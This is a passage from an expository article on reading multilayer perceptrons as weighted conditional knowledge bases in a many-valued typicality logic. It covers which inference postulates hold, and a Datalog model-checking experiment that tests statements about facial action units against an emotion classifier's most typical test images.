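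- in a **φ-coherent** model, C(x) = φ(w₁D₁(x) + … + wₘDₘ(x)), where φ is a function from the real numbers to the interval from 0 to 1.

Each concept may have its own φ, and the third condition uses the plain sum even when C(x) is 0. All three kinds of model must also satisfy any strict inclusions and facts in the knowledge base.

The degrees of Reddy and Opus satisfy the condition for a faithful model. They would not satisfy it if Reddy were a penguin to degree 0.9, because his degree would then be higher than Opus's even though his sum is lower.

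Faithfulness is a weak requirement. A model in which all four faces were happy to degree 0.5 would still be faithful, because no face would outrank another. Coherence rules out that model because the four sums differ, but it fixes only the order of the faces. Degrees of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.1 for faces a to d would be coherent, although the happy unit never produces them. Only φ-coherence determines the degrees. *From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and back* (Giordano, 2021) introduced φ-coherence while extending the approach to weighted arguments.

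φ-coherence reproduces the network's activations, as in the case of the happy unit. For face b, half a smile without a frown, the three conditionals contribute 4 × 0.5, −3 × 0 and −1 × 1, which sum to 1. The logistic function turns this into 0.731, the unit's activation. The same calculation gives the unit's activations for the other three faces.

The bird example shows how much stricter φ-coherence is than the other two conditions. The same sum, 120, goes with degree 1 for Reddy as a bird but degree 0.8 for Opus as a penguin, so no single φ can produce both. The logistic function would also be unsuitable for these weights, because it would turn Reddy's sum of 30 as a penguin into a degree less than a trillionth below 1, making him almost fully a penguin. Weights chosen to rank animals sensibly can therefore give absurd degrees when used as network weights.

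The activation function determines which of these conditions a network's interpretation is sure to satisfy.

| Activation function | Faithful | Coherent | φ-coherent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always increasing, such as the logistic function | yes | yes | yes |
| Never decreasing but flat in places, such as a threshold | yes | not always | yes |
| Rising and then falling | not always | not always | yes |

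If a threshold unit outputs 1 for every sum above 0, two stimuli with sums of 1 and 5 both get degree 1. They are equally typical even though their sums differ. Flat stretches in the activation function produce such ties, which are allowed under faithfulness but not under coherence.

Even φ-coherence requires that activations lie between 0 and 1 and that each depends only on the unit's own sum. Two popular activation functions don't meet these requirements. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) outputs any positive sum unchanged, so its activation has no upper limit. The softmax function makes the activations of the output units add up to 1, so each one depends on the sums of the others. The network that satisfied "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" uses ReLU in its hidden layers and softmax at the output, so this form of the translation does not cover it, although its interpretation can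 still be checked against data. To derive statements from weights, Alviano and colleagues trained a different network, with logistic units throughout.

### Two correspondence results

Alviano and colleagues prove that the translation fits the network in both directions, provided that every unit has a concept name.

The first result is that, for any finite, non-empty set of stimuli, the network's preferential interpretation is a φ-coherent model of its knowledge base. The proof uses the definition of the interpretation, which sets Cₖ(x) equal to the activation of unit k for stimulus x. The network computes this activation by applying φ to the weighted sum of the incoming activations, including the bias. The incoming activations are the degrees Cⱼ(x), and their weights are the weights of the conditionals for Cₖ. Substituting the degrees for the activations gives the condition for φ-coherence.

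The second result applies to any φ-coherent model of the knowledge base, whether or not it came from running the network. For any element x of the model, giving each unit k the activation Cₖ(x) puts the network in a stationary state, meaning that recomputing any unit's activation from its inputs would not change it. The proof uses the same substitution in reverse.

In a network without loops, a stationary state is an input and the activations it causes. An element with smile 0.2 and frown 0.9 must have happy at about 0.05, because the happy unit's sum is −2.9. No φ-coherent model contains an element with smile 1, frown 0 and happy 0.5. The conditionals don't constrain the inputs, because none of them starts from an input, so a model may contain combinations of muscle movements that no face could make.

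In a network with loops, the same input can allow several stationary states. Suppose unit A's only incoming connection is from itself, with weight 25, and let φ divide the sum by 5 and clip the result to between 0 and 1. On the truth scale 0, 1/5, …, 1, activations of 0 and 1 are stationary, but any value in between jumps to 1. Alviano and colleagues use conditionals of this kind in their work on complexity to force a concept to be fully true or fully false.

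The first result alone does not rule out models of the knowledge base that the network could never produce. Many coherent models of the happy unit's conditionals are of this kind. The second result shows that the network can produce every φ-coherent model, so a statement derived from the knowledge base describes only this network's behaviour.

### Is this more than new notation?

The condition for φ-coherence is the equation of a unit with degrees of membership in place of activations, which is why both proofs are short. The happy unit's numbers are still 4, −3 and −1 after the translation, so one could fairly object that the translation rewrites the equation without explaining it.

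The objection is even stronger for a network of realistic size. The network that Alviano and colleagues trained to separate happy faces from others has 17 inputs, two hidden layers of 50 and 25 units, and one output. Its 2,125 connections and 76 biases give a knowledge base of 2,201 weighted conditionals. Each conditional starts from a hidden unit or the output, and the ones for the output refer only to hidden units, so none directly connects happiness with a muscle.

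The list is therefore no better than the weights as an explanation of the network. The case for the translation depends on what follows from the list, so "follows" needs a definition. Defining it as truth in every φ-coherent model would make typicality useless, because a typicality inclusion would then follow from a network's knowledge base only when the strict inclusion did. This is because each stationary state forms a φ-coherent model by itself. For example, face d alone forms a φ-coherent model of the happy unit's conditionals. In that model d, a plain frown, is the typical happy face because there is no other, so "typical happy faces smile" is false.

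Alviano and colleagues avoid this by also defining entailment over canonical models, which are large enough to contain every combination of degrees that occurs in any φ-coherent model. In a canonical model for the happy unit, smile and frown take all values from 0 to 1 in every combination. The sum is highest when smile is 1 and frown is 0, so only such faces are typical. Two short statements follow to degree 1:

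- T(happy) ⊑ smile, "typical happy faces smile";
- T(happy) ⊑ ¬frown, "typical happy faces do not frown".

Both statements already held for the four faces. The derivation shows that they also hold when the domain includes every possible input, which no finite test could show for a continuous range of inputs. The derivation also makes the statements independent of incidental features of the network. For example, adding a hidden unit whose outgoing weights are all 0 lengthens the list of conditionals but does not change what follows from it about inputs and outputs.

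*An ASP approach for reasoning on neural networks* gives examples from networks trained on a standard set of test problems for learning algorithms, in which they classify imaginary robots. In the first problem, a robot belongs to the class if its jacket is red or its head and body have the same shape. The network has 17 inputs for the features, three hidden units and one output. If every unit connects to every unit in the next layer, the network's knowledge base has 58 conditionals. A solver proved from these conditionals that typical members of the class satisfy the rule. It also showed that two narrower rules do not follow, one without the red jacket and one without the case where head and body are both octagonal, so the network had learned the whole rule.

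We would expect the rule to follow, because the network classified every robot correctly. The statements about its hidden units are more informative. For example, the first hidden unit had no name before, but now has a readable description. Robots that are typical for it have a red jacket, or else neither their head nor their body is round.

In another problem, the training data contained wrong labels, and the network rejected some robots that belonged to the class. The solver could still prove that typical rejected robots do not satisfy the rule when it used six degrees of truth, but not when it used two. With two degrees, every rejected robot counts as typical, including those rejected wrongly, whereas with six, only those the network rejected most strongly do. A statement derived from the weights can therefore be short and true but leave out errors near the boundary.

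The robots are a weak test of the method's usefulness. Their features allow only 432 combinations, so a few lines of ordinary code could run the network on all of them and find the same statements true. The solver also could only check statements it was given. The researchers knew the rule in advance, and someone had to think of the descriptions of the hidden units. The logic defines precisely what makes such a description correct, but it doesn't provide a way to find one.

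For the network with 2,201 conditionals, trying every input is no longer practical. One statement that follows is

T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 ≥ 1/5

or "typical happy faces show, at least slightly, a raised inner brow, raised cheeks, raised lip corners or dimples". This is much shorter than the list and uses only terms that a psychologist would recognise. It is also weak, as it requires only one of four movements and only at the lowest intensity.

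Adding an axiom can make a stronger statement provable. Alviano and colleagues assumed that three other muscle movements, a wrinkled nose, a raised upper lip and a raised chin, are incompatible with happiness. They excluded these movements with the strict inclusion au9 ⊔ au10 ⊔ au17 ⊑ ⊥ ≥ 1, where ⊥ is the concept with no members. The solver then proved the statement about happy faces at 3/5, a level it could not settle without the axiom. In *Verifying Properties of a MultiLayer Network for the Recognition of Basic Emotions*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues describe using strict and defeasible inclusions together as combining empirical knowledge with elicited knowledge, which is obtained from people.

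This example shows that the translation puts a network's weights and a person's assumptions into one language, with one definition of what follows from both. It does not show that the logic is indispensable, because an engineer could also impose such a restriction directly on the network's equations. As the objection says, the list of conditionals restates the weights, but the statements derived from the list do not. How much those statements explain depends on how short and strong they are, and the ones about the happy faces are still rather weak.

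### What a single weight means

In "Typical happy faces frown, −3", the −3 means that a full frown lowers the sum for happy by 3. The wording is odd because the −3 is easily misread as the degree to which the claim is true. A more natural wording would be "frowning counts against being a typical happy face, with strength 3".

Rewriting the conditional can remove the negative weight. If "not frown" has the degree 1 − frown, then −3 × frown equals 3 × (not frown) − 3. The happy unit therefore has exactly the same φ-coherent models under these conditionals:

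- T(happy) ⊑ smile, +4
- T(happy) ⊑ ¬frown, +3
- T(happy) ⊑ ⊤, −4

"Typical happy faces do not frown, +3" is easier to understand, and here it agrees with the statement derived earlier. The same rewriting works for any negative weight, but it changes the bias.

Positive weights pose a harder problem, because a conditional with a positive weight can still be false. The bird example from Alviano and colleagues also includes the conditionals "typical canaries are yellow" (+30) and "typical canaries are red" (+20), while a strict inclusion prevents anything from being both colors. In a coherent model with two canaries that differ only in color, one yellow and one red, the yellow one has the higher sum. It is therefore the only typical canary, and "typical canaries are red" is false despite its weight of +20.

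Giordano and Theseider Dupré state that in the two-valued version of their semantics, unlike in other preferential logics of typicality, a model does not have to satisfy all the typicality inclusions in the knowledge base. Only the sum of the weighted conditionals for a concept determines which individuals are typical, so some conditionals can outweigh others.

In a network, hidden units can compete in the same way without any added axiom. Suppose two logistic hidden units receive the same input, one with weight −10 and bias +5, the other with weight +10 and bias −5. Their activations always add to 1. An output unit has weight +5 on the first and +1 on the second. It is most active when the input is 0, where the second hidden unit has an activation of only 0.007. The conditional "Typical cases of the output are cases of the second hidden unit" therefore has a degree of truth of 0.007, even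 though its weight in the knowledge base is +1.

The conditional for a bias shows most clearly that a weighted conditional is not an ordinary assertion. "Typical happy faces belong to ⊤" is true of any faces, since everything belongs to ⊤. In the logic of Kraus and colleagues, adding a conditional that is true in every model would change nothing. Here, changing the bias conditional's weight from −1 to −4, with the other conditionals unchanged, would lower the activation for a plain smile from 0.953 to 0.5. The weighted conditionals are better understood as entries in a scoring table for typical cases. Whether typical happy faces frown has to be derived from the whole table, because the sign of a single entry does not determine the answer.

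## Which inferences the typicality statements allow

A reader who learns that typical happy faces have raised cheeks, and that typical happy faces have raised lip corners, will conclude that typical happy faces have both. This inference is valid only under some definitions of "and". Other inferences that seem just as natural can lead from true statements about a network to false ones. For example, typical penguins are birds and typical birds fly, but chaining these statements gives the false conclusion that typical penguins fly.

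### The six postulates

The KLM postulates are six rules of inference named after Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor. As Lehmann and Magidor recall, a conditional holds in all preferential models of a set of conditionals exactly when it can be derived from that set using these rules.

| Postulate | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | T(A) ⊑ A | Typical happy faces are happy. |
| Left logical equivalence | If A and B are equivalent and T(A) ⊑ C, then T(B) ⊑ C | Whatever holds of typical "happy and surprised" faces holds of typical "surprised and happy" faces. |
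| Right weakening | If C ⊑ D is valid and T(A) ⊑ C, then T(A) ⊑ D | If typical happy faces have raised cheeks, they have raised cheeks or dimples. |
| And | If T(A) ⊑ C and T(A) ⊑ D, then T(A) ⊑ C ⊓ D | If typical happy faces have raised cheeks and typical happy faces have raised lip corners, they have both. |
| Or | If T(A) ⊑ C and T(B) ⊑ C, then T(A ⊔ B) ⊑ C | If typical happy faces and typical surprised faces have an open mouth, so do typical "happy or surprised" faces. |
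| Cautious monotonicity | If T(A) ⊑ D and T(A) ⊑ C, then T(A ⊓ D) ⊑ C | If typical happy faces have raised cheeks and raised lip corners, then typical happy faces with raised cheeks have raised lip corners. |

"Equivalent" and "valid" refer to every possible interpretation, so a regularity that happens to hold in the data is not enough.

Alviano and colleagues prove that, with Gödel's operations, every interpretation satisfies all six postulates for statements of degree 1. The postulates therefore apply both to statements checked on stimuli and to statements derived from the weights. But two checked statements can be combined only if they concern the same stimuli. If one is true on the training images and the other on the test images, we can't combine them to draw a conclusion about either set.

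The proof for cautious monotonicity is short. Under Gödel's implication, T(A) ⊑ C has degree 1 exactly when every typical A belongs to C at least as strongly as to A. Suppose that T(A) ⊑ D and T(A) ⊑ C both have degree 1, and let m be the highest degree of A in the domain. If m is 0, there are no typical As and nothing to prove. Otherwise:

1. Take a typical A, called y. Then A(y) = m, and the first premise gives D(y) ≥ m, so y belongs to A ⊓ D to degree min{A(y), D(y)} = m.
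2. Nothing belongs to A ⊓ D more strongly than to A, so m is also the highest degree of A ⊓ D.
3. Any typical member x of A ⊓ D therefore has min{A(x), D(x)} = m, which requires A(x) = m. So x is a typical A.
4. The second premise gives C(x) ≥ m, so "T(A ⊓ D)(x) implies C(x)" has degree 1.

Steps 1 and 3 together show that the typical As and the typical members of A ⊓ D are the same individuals. For example, if typical happy faces have raised cheeks, then the typical happy faces are the same as the typical happy faces with raised cheeks, so any conclusion about one group also holds for the other.

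"Or" does not always permit reasoning by cases, for example when a network has a unit for glasses that can take intermediate values.

| Face | happy | glasses | smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0 | 1 |

When the negation of a degree a is 1 − a, face 2 is the typical happy face with glasses and face 3 is the typical happy face without them. Both smile, but face 1, the typical happy face, does not. In classical logic, "happy" is equivalent to "happy with glasses, or happy without glasses". With degrees, the two concepts differ because face 1 belongs to the second only to degree 0.5.

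### Lower degrees and other operations

Most statements about the emotion networks, such as T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 2/5, have a lower bound well below 1. Alviano and colleagues report that five of the six postulates still hold when every typicality inclusion in them has the same lower bound k. Two statements with lower bounds of 2/5 and 3/5 can therefore be joined with "and" into one with a lower bound of 2/5.

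The exception is cautious monotonicity. Suppose one face has happiness 1, a raised lip corner at 0.4 and raised cheeks at 0.8, while a second has happiness 0.8, a raised lip corner at 0.8 and raised cheeks at 0. The first is the typical happy face, and it shows both movements to at least 0.4. But the typical happy face with a raised lip corner is the second, since min{0.8, 0.8} exceeds min{1, 0.4}, and its cheeks are not raised.

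Giordano (2021), in *On the KLM properties of a fuzzy DL with Typicality*, found the same problem in an earlier version of the logic when she read "typical As are Cs" as true to some degree above 0. Her weaker rule requires degree 1 only for the inclusion T(A) ⊑ D, whose property D moves to the left-hand side. The proof above supports the same fix here, because steps 1 to 3 use only that premise. This means that one can safely add a property to the description of a category only if it holds fully of the typical cases.

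The choice of fuzzy operations matters even at degree 1. If a single face is happy, raises its cheeks and raises its lip corners, all to degree 0.8, both simple inclusions have degree 1. But the two movements together have degree only 0.6 under Łukasiewicz's "and", max{a + b − 1, 0}, and 0.64 under the product, so the inclusion for both movements drops to degree 0.8 in each logic. "Or" fails for the opposite reason. Two degrees of 0.5 combine to 1 under Łukasiewicz's "or" and to 0.75 under the product version, so a face can belong to "happy or surprised" more strongly than to either part.

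Cautious monotonicity fails in these logics too. Suppose one face belongs to both A and D to degree 0.8, and another belongs to A to degree 0.7 and to D to degree 1. The first is the typical member of A, but the second is the typical member of A ⊓ D. The premises cover only typical members of A, so they don't apply to the second face.

The group's earlier all-or-nothing definition of T fails in different ways. It breaks reflexivity, as with face a in the four-face example.

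| Operations | Typicality operator | Degree | Postulates that fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | graded | 1 | none |
| Gödel | graded | below 1 | cautious monotonicity |
| Łukasiewicz or product | graded | 1 | and, or, cautious monotonicity |
| Gödel | all-or-nothing | 1 | reflexivity |
| Łukasiewicz or product | all-or-nothing | 1 | reflexivity, or |

*Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics* states that the postulates also hold in Zadeh's logic, which has the same "and" and "or" as Gödel's. This is doubtful for the graded operator. Giordano defines Zadeh's implication as max{1 − a, b}, so if a typical happy face is happy to degree 0.8, "typical happy faces are happy" is true of it only to degree 0.8.

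### Typical happy faces with glasses

Cautious monotonicity lets a reader add a property that the typical cases are known to have. People often want to go further and add any property that the typical cases are not known to lack. The rule for this is rational monotonicity:

If T(A) ⊑ C holds and T(A) ⊑ ¬B does not, then T(A ⊓ B) ⊑ C holds.

Lehmann and Magidor consider this rule essential. They argue that nobody should have to withdraw a conclusion after learning something their earlier beliefs did not rule out. But Alviano and colleagues use two individuals, x and z, to show that the typicality logic violates the rule. Here A can stand for happy, B for glasses and C for raised lip corners.

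| | A (happy) | B (glasses) | C (lip corners) | A ⊓ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| z | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The only typical happy face is x. It is happy to degree 0.8 and its lip corners are raised to degree 0.9. Since 0.8 ≤ 0.9, T(A) ⊑ C has degree 1. "Typical happy faces have no glasses" does not reach degree 1, because x lacks glasses only to degree 0.7, or to degree 0 under Gödel negation. Both premises of the rule are therefore satisfied. The typical happy face with glasses is z, which fits that description to degree 0.5, but its lip corners are raised only to degree 0.4, so T(A ⊓ B) ⊑ C has degree 0.4 and the rule fails.

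This could not happen with a single ordering. Lehmann and Magidor's proof for that case assumes that the ordering sorts all states into ranks. If "typical As are not Bs" is false, one of the most normal A states, t, is also a B state. The most normal A-and-B states are then at least as normal as t, so they are among the most normal A states, and C holds in them. In the typicality logic, each concept also ranks the individuals, but A and A ⊓ B rank them differently. Face x comes before z as a happy face and after z as a happy face with glasses. The most typical A ⊓ B individuals therefore need not be among the most typical A individuals. *A framework for Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* notes that its two-valued version reduces to the semantics of Kraus and colleagues when all the preference relations coincide, leaving a single ordering.

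The failure also requires intermediate degrees. If every face either wears glasses or does not, min{A(x), B(x)} equals A(x) for the faces that wear them, so the two orderings agree on those faces and rational monotonicity is valid for glasses. The rule is still of limited use, because T(happy) often contains a single face. If that face has no glasses, "typical happy faces have no glasses" is true and the rule does not apply.

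So what holds of typical happy faces need not hold of typical happy faces with glasses, and anyone interested in the second group has to test a separate statement about it. Whether the missing rule is a defect depends on the purpose. According to *Temporal Many-valued Conditional Logics*, it is still debated whether the KLM properties are desirable in general. Lehmann and Magidor had in mind someone who must form expectations from incomplete information, and a default guess about glasses is valuable to that person. But the purpose here is to describe a network. The statement about faces with glasses in the table above is largely false, so a rule that allowed us to infer it would misdescribe the network.

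### Irrelevant properties

Some properties should make no difference to what we infer. From "birds normally fly", people conclude that yellow birds normally fly. This does not follow from the six postulates, because they allow models in which yellow birds are abnormal and do not fly. Lehmann and Magidor regard this as a reason to go beyond the postulates. Their proposal, rational closure, treats every case as being as normal as the knowledge base permits, so it follows that yellow birds normally fly.

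A weighted knowledge base handles irrelevant properties by leaving them out of its sums. The conditionals for Bird mention flying, wings and feathers but not color, so Reddy's sum of 120 would be the same if he were yellow. Alviano and colleagues present this argument informally. Giordano points out that a formal proof would need a domain large enough to contain a typical yellow bird, which canonical models are meant to supply.

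The happy unit with weights +4 on smile and −3 on frown shows why the domain matters. Suppose the network also has an input for glasses that is not connected to this unit. If the domain contains every combination of inputs, some full smiles without a frown come with glasses, and "typical happy faces with glasses smile" has degree 1. If the domain contains only the four faces a to d, and only b, the half smile, wears glasses, the same statement has degree 0.5. Face b is then the typical happy face with glasses because there is no other face with glasses to compare it with.

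*Inference with System W Satisfies Syntax Splitting* (2022) uses a stricter test of irrelevance. If a knowledge base divides into parts that share no vocabulary, conclusions about one part should not depend on the others. The six postulates alone fail this test, and so does Judea Pearl's system Z, which is closely related to rational closure. Trained networks seldom divide this way, because an input usually has at least a small weight on every unit in the next layer. The question is then how much glasses matter to such a network, and the lack of an obvious connection does not answer it.

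### Exceptional subclasses

Penguins are exceptional birds because they do not fly, but they still have wings. Some systems of default reasoning fail to infer that penguins have wings because they treat penguins as exceptional, which is known as the drowning problem. *Possibility and Necessity Functions over Non-classical Logics* (2013) shows how this happens under Pearl's ranking. The ranking puts "birds fly" and "birds have wings" on a lower level, and "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" on a higher one. Information about a penguin conflicts with the lower level, so the method discards that whole level, including the rule about wings, which plays no part in the conflict.

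Rational closure has the same problem, but Lehmann and Magidor defend the result. Suppose that most Swedes are tall and blond, and that Jon is a short Swede. Rational closure doesn't let us infer anything about his hair. If it let us infer that he was blond, and only half of short Swedes were blond, we couldn't correct the mistake by adding another conditional, because "short Swedes are normally not blond" would also be wrong.

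Other systems do let exceptional subclasses inherit properties. *Nonmonotonic Inferences with Qualitative Conditionals based on Preferred Structures on Worlds* (2020) shows that system W supports the inference that penguins have wings, and reports the same kind of inheritance for c-inference, which builds on Kern-Isberner's penalty points. Lehmann's later lexicographic closure, which compares cases by the conditionals they satisfy, also avoids the drowning problem. *Towards Non-Monotonic Entailment in Propositional Defeasible Standpoint Logic* (2026) notes that lexicographic closure preserves every conclusion of rational closure.

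In the weighted semantics, penguins inherit the properties of birds through the conditional "typical penguins are birds, +100". Having wings raises the degree to which an animal counts as a bird, and this degree enters the weighted sum for Penguin. Comparing three black animals with feathers shows the effect, if the degree for Bird is taken to be its weighted sum divided by 120.

| Animal | Sum for Bird | Degree of Bird | Sum for Penguin |
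|---|---|---|---|
| Wings, does not fly | 100 | 0.83 | 83 + 50 = 133 |
| No wings, does not fly | 50 | 0.42 | 42 + 50 = 92 |
| Wings, flies | 120 | 1 | 100 − 70 + 50 = 80 |

As long as the degree for Penguin rises with its sum, the winged animal that does not fly is the most typical penguin. The exception about flying overrides only that property. Lehmann and Magidor's objection is also weaker here, because adding a negative weight can offset an inherited property without asserting its opposite.

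However, this inheritance depends on the activation function. The logistic function turns sums this large into degrees very close to 1, so on a finite truth scale the two flightless animals are birds to the same degree. They are therefore equally typical penguins, and "typical penguins have wings" falls to degree 0.

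## Checking statements against data

The simplest way to test whether "typical happy faces have raised lip corners" is true of a network is to run the network on a set of faces and check its activations. Logicians call this model checking because it tests a statement in one given interpretation. The interpretation here is the table of activations recorded for the chosen stimuli, called the preferential interpretation.

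### The procedure

To check T(C) ⊑ D ≥ α with Gödel's operations, Alviano and colleagues go through the table in two steps:

1. Compute C(x) for every stimulus x in Δ to find the typical Cs.
2. For each typical C, compute D(x) and test whether C(x) ≤ D(x) or D(x) ≥ α.

The statement holds if every typical C passes the test, and any typical C that fails is a counterexample. A strict inclusion requires the same test on all the stimuli. One can also check an upper bound, T(C) ⊑ D ≤ α, which holds if at least one stimulus brings the value down to α or below.

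Checking a statement takes time polynomial in the size of the table and the length of the statement. The table has one entry for each pair of a stimulus and a named unit, but the check uses only the columns for concepts in the statement. Once the network has processed the stimuli, the hidden layers therefore add no time to the check unless the statement mentions hidden units.

Bartoli, Botta and colleagues automated the procedure in *Model Checking Verification of MultiLayer Perceptrons in Datalog* (2022). A Datalog program consists of facts and if-then rules, and a computer derives everything that follows from them. Each stimulus becomes a fact that lists its activations as whole numbers. For example, on a scale of fifths, an image with happiness 1 and au12 at 4/5 is listed with the numbers 5 and 4. One group of rules computes the degrees of compound concepts, and another finds the typical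 stimuli. A final group compares degrees with the required minimum and lists the counterexamples, so that a user can look at those images.

The rules for typicality need negation, because a degree is the highest only if no stimulus reaches the next step up. Negation can leave a set of rules with several models or none. Bartoli and colleagues avoid this by writing the rules so that the program can always determine whether a fact holds before another rule relies on its absence. The program then has exactly one model, which is the network's rounded interpretation, so the solver does not have to search. The running time grows at most in proportion to the number of stimuli, the length of the statement and the number of steps on the truth scale.

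### What rounding does to "typical"

The program works on a truth scale of 0, 1/n, …, 1, so it first rounds every activation to the nearest value on the scale. An activation exactly halfway between two values goes to the lower one. For n = 5, activations up to 0.1 become 0, those above 0.1 and up to 0.3 become 0.2, and so on, until those above 0.9 become 1.

| Activation | Degree |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 0 |
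| above 0.1, up to 0.3 | 1/5 |
| above 0.3, up to 0.5 | 2/5 |
| above 0.5, up to 0.7 | 3/5 |
| above 0.7, up to 0.9 | 4/5 |
| above 0.9 | 1 |

Bartoli and colleagues chose n = 5 because people who code facial movements by hand grade each one on five levels, plus absence. But the program also rounds the network's outputs this way, which affects which faces count as typical. Every image with a happiness output above 0.9 gets degree 1 and counts as typical. This makes 255 of the 1,194 test images typical happy faces in the group's main experiment.

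With n steps, the cut-off for degree 1 is 1 − 1/(2n), which is 0.75 for n = 2 and 0.95 for n = 10. A finer scale measures the muscles more precisely, but it also raises the output an image needs to count as typical. The reason for choosing five steps concerns only the muscles, and nobody has argued that the resulting 0.9 is the right cut-off for a typical happy face. If no image exceeds 0.9, the images on the next occupied step count as typical instead, so for a less confident network a "typical" face might have an output of 0.75.

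Rounding also makes the choice of typical cases depend on the scale of the outputs, whereas exact activations make it depend only on their order. In the example with four faces, only the plain smile, with an activation of 0.953, is typical for the happy unit on the five-step scale, and "typical happy faces smile" has degree 1. Tripling the unit's weights and bias raises the half smile from 0.731 to 0.953, which makes it typical too and lowers the statement's degree to 2/5. Yet the four faces stay in the same order, and none crosses the 0.5 mark. Longer training can have a similar effect on a real classifier, because it tends to push outputs towards 0 and 1.

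On the other hand, when rounding gives all the typical images degree 1, "T(C)(x) implies D(x)" has the same degree as D(x) under Gödel's, Łukasiewicz's and product logic. The degree of the inclusion is therefore the lowest degree of D among the typical images. The result is also the same whether typicality is graded, as in the 2024 article, or all-or-nothing, as in the Datalog paper.

### The four-emotion experiment

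The photographs came from RAF-DB, a collection of almost 30,000 images of faces with emotion labels. Alviano and colleagues used the 4,283 images whose only label was surprise, fear, happiness or anger. Some of these emotions were much more common than others, so the researchers removed images from the larger classes and added altered copies, such as rotated or flipped ones, to the smaller classes. This produced 5,975 images.

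OpenFace 2.0, a program that analyses faces, then estimated the intensity of 17 action units in each image. The researchers rescaled these intensities to match the distribution they expected from human coders, and used them as the network's inputs. The network had three hidden layers of 1,800, 1,200 and 600 units and one output for each emotion, with about 2.9 million connections in total. Its F1 score was 0.744. A perfect classifier scores 1, and the score falls when a classifier misses members of a class or wrongly assigns other cases to it. Alviano and colleagues describe the quality of the data as "not very high", and left out the other emotions to reach a reasonable accuracy.

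The domain Δ consisted of the 1,194 test images. The statements concerned only inputs and outputs, so the checks needed at most 21 numbers per image, about 25,000 in all. The table below gives selected results, with the four middle columns showing the number of counterexamples for each minimum degree of the statement.

| Statement | ≥ 1/5 | ≥ 2/5 | ≥ 3/5 | ≥ 4/5 | Typical images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
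| T(happiness) ⊑ au12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 35 | 255 |
| T(happiness) ⊑ au6 ⊓ au12 | 6 | 15 | 23 | 98 | 255 |
| T(happiness) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au6 ⊔ au12 ⊔ au14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 22 | 255 |
| T(surprise) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au5 | 54 | 66 | 79 | 140 | 294 |
| T(surprise) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au15 ⊔ au20 ⊔ au26 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 59 | 294 |
| T(fear) ⊑ au1 ⊔ au2 ⊔ au4 ⊔ au5 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 21 | 45 |
| T(anger) ⊑ au4 ⊔ au5 ⊔ au7 ⊔ au23 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 44 | 212 |

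The first row shows that the lip corners (au12) are raised to at least 2/5 in every typical happy face. One face is at exactly 2/5, 34 are at 3/5, and the other 220 are at 4/5 or 1. Adding the raised cheeks (au6) makes the statement much weaker. Six typical happy faces do not show both movements even at 1/5. All six have raised lip corners, so they must lack raised cheeks.

Of the 294 typical surprised faces, 54 have neither raised brows (au1 and au2) nor raised upper eyelids (au5). The statement in the next row adds three mouth movements as alternatives: lowered lip corners (au15), stretched lips (au20) and a dropped jaw (au26). Only two faces fail that statement at 1/5, so at least 52 of the 54 must show one of the mouth movements. A user who expected surprise to be visible around the eyes would learn from these counterexamples that it can show in the mouth instead.

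However, a statement with more alternatives is easier to satisfy, whatever the network has learned. If OpenFace detected a dropped jaw in most of the photographs, we would expect it to detect one in most of the typical surprised faces too. The counts do not include the other faces, so they cannot rule this out. Checking the opposite direction, such as "typical faces with a dropped jaw are surprised", would help. Alviano and colleagues mention inclusions in that direction but report no results for them.

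Without the typicality operator, the statements about happiness in the first and third rows fail even at 1/5. So at least one test image has a happiness output above 0.1 even though it shows none of the four movements in the third row.

The typicality statements succeed, but they cover fewer images. The network's four outputs add up to 1, so no image can have a high output for two emotions, and the four groups of typical faces do not overlap. Together the groups contain 806 images. The other 388, about a third of the test set, are not typical of any emotion, so the statements do not describe them. In *Towards a Conditional and Multi-preferential Approach to Explainability of Neural Network Models*, Alviano, Bartoli and colleagues (2022) see the focus on typical cases as useful because it directs attention to cases "far from borderline".

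### Where the statements came from

Like the solver in the robot experiments, the procedure tests only statements that someone supplies. Bartoli and colleagues took the combinations of muscle movements from a table in a 2008 psychology paper by Bridget Waller and colleagues. The experiment therefore measured how well the network's clearest examples match what psychologists already believed about these emotions. Bartoli and colleagues acknowledge that in a field with less prior knowledge, the results could be more useful but also harder to find.

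Each check takes little computation, so for each emotion a computer could easily test all 3,213 ways to join up to four of the 17 action units with "or". But such a large search would also find statements that hold only by accident on these images. Anyone who did this would need a second set of images to confirm the results, and a way to separate informative statements from ones that are true of nearly every face.

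Few experiments have tested this approach. *A typicality based interpretation of neural networks*, a master's thesis by Bartoli (2022), applied it to emotions and action units, and the Datalog paper and the 2024 article both report the experiment above. A conference summary by Alviano and colleagues from June 2024 describes the same experiments. A limited search found no later experiment of this kind and none by an independent group. So nobody seems to have tested whether the method gives useful results with other data, or when used by people who did not develop it.

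### When one image decides the verdict

A typicality inclusion can have exceptions only among the less typical cases. The statement T(happiness) ⊑ au12 ≥ 3/5 is therefore false, even though 254 of the 255 typical happy faces satisfy it. The remaining face has raised lip corners only to degree 2/5, and this one face sets the degree of the inclusion at 2/5.

This makes the verdict fragile. OpenFace may have misread that one photograph. The verdict also depends on the rounding rule, which counts an intensity of 0.50 as 2/5 and 0.51 as 3/5. A larger test set makes the problem worse, because once some images have reached degree 1, further images can add counterexamples but can't remove any.

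The lowest value also doesn't reflect how many exceptions there are. "Typical happy faces have raised cheeks and raised lip corners" and "typical surprised faces have raised brows or raised upper eyelids" both have degree 0, the worst possible. But only 6 of 255 faces (2%) are exceptions to the first statement, compared with 54 of 294 (18%) for the second, so the counterexample counts are more informative than the verdicts.

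Bartoli and colleagues offer a probability as an alternative. Using Zadeh's definition of the probability of a fuzzy concept, they take the conditional probability of D given C to be the probability of "C and D" divided by the probability of C. If all stimuli are equally probable and the typical Cs have degree 1, this simplifies to

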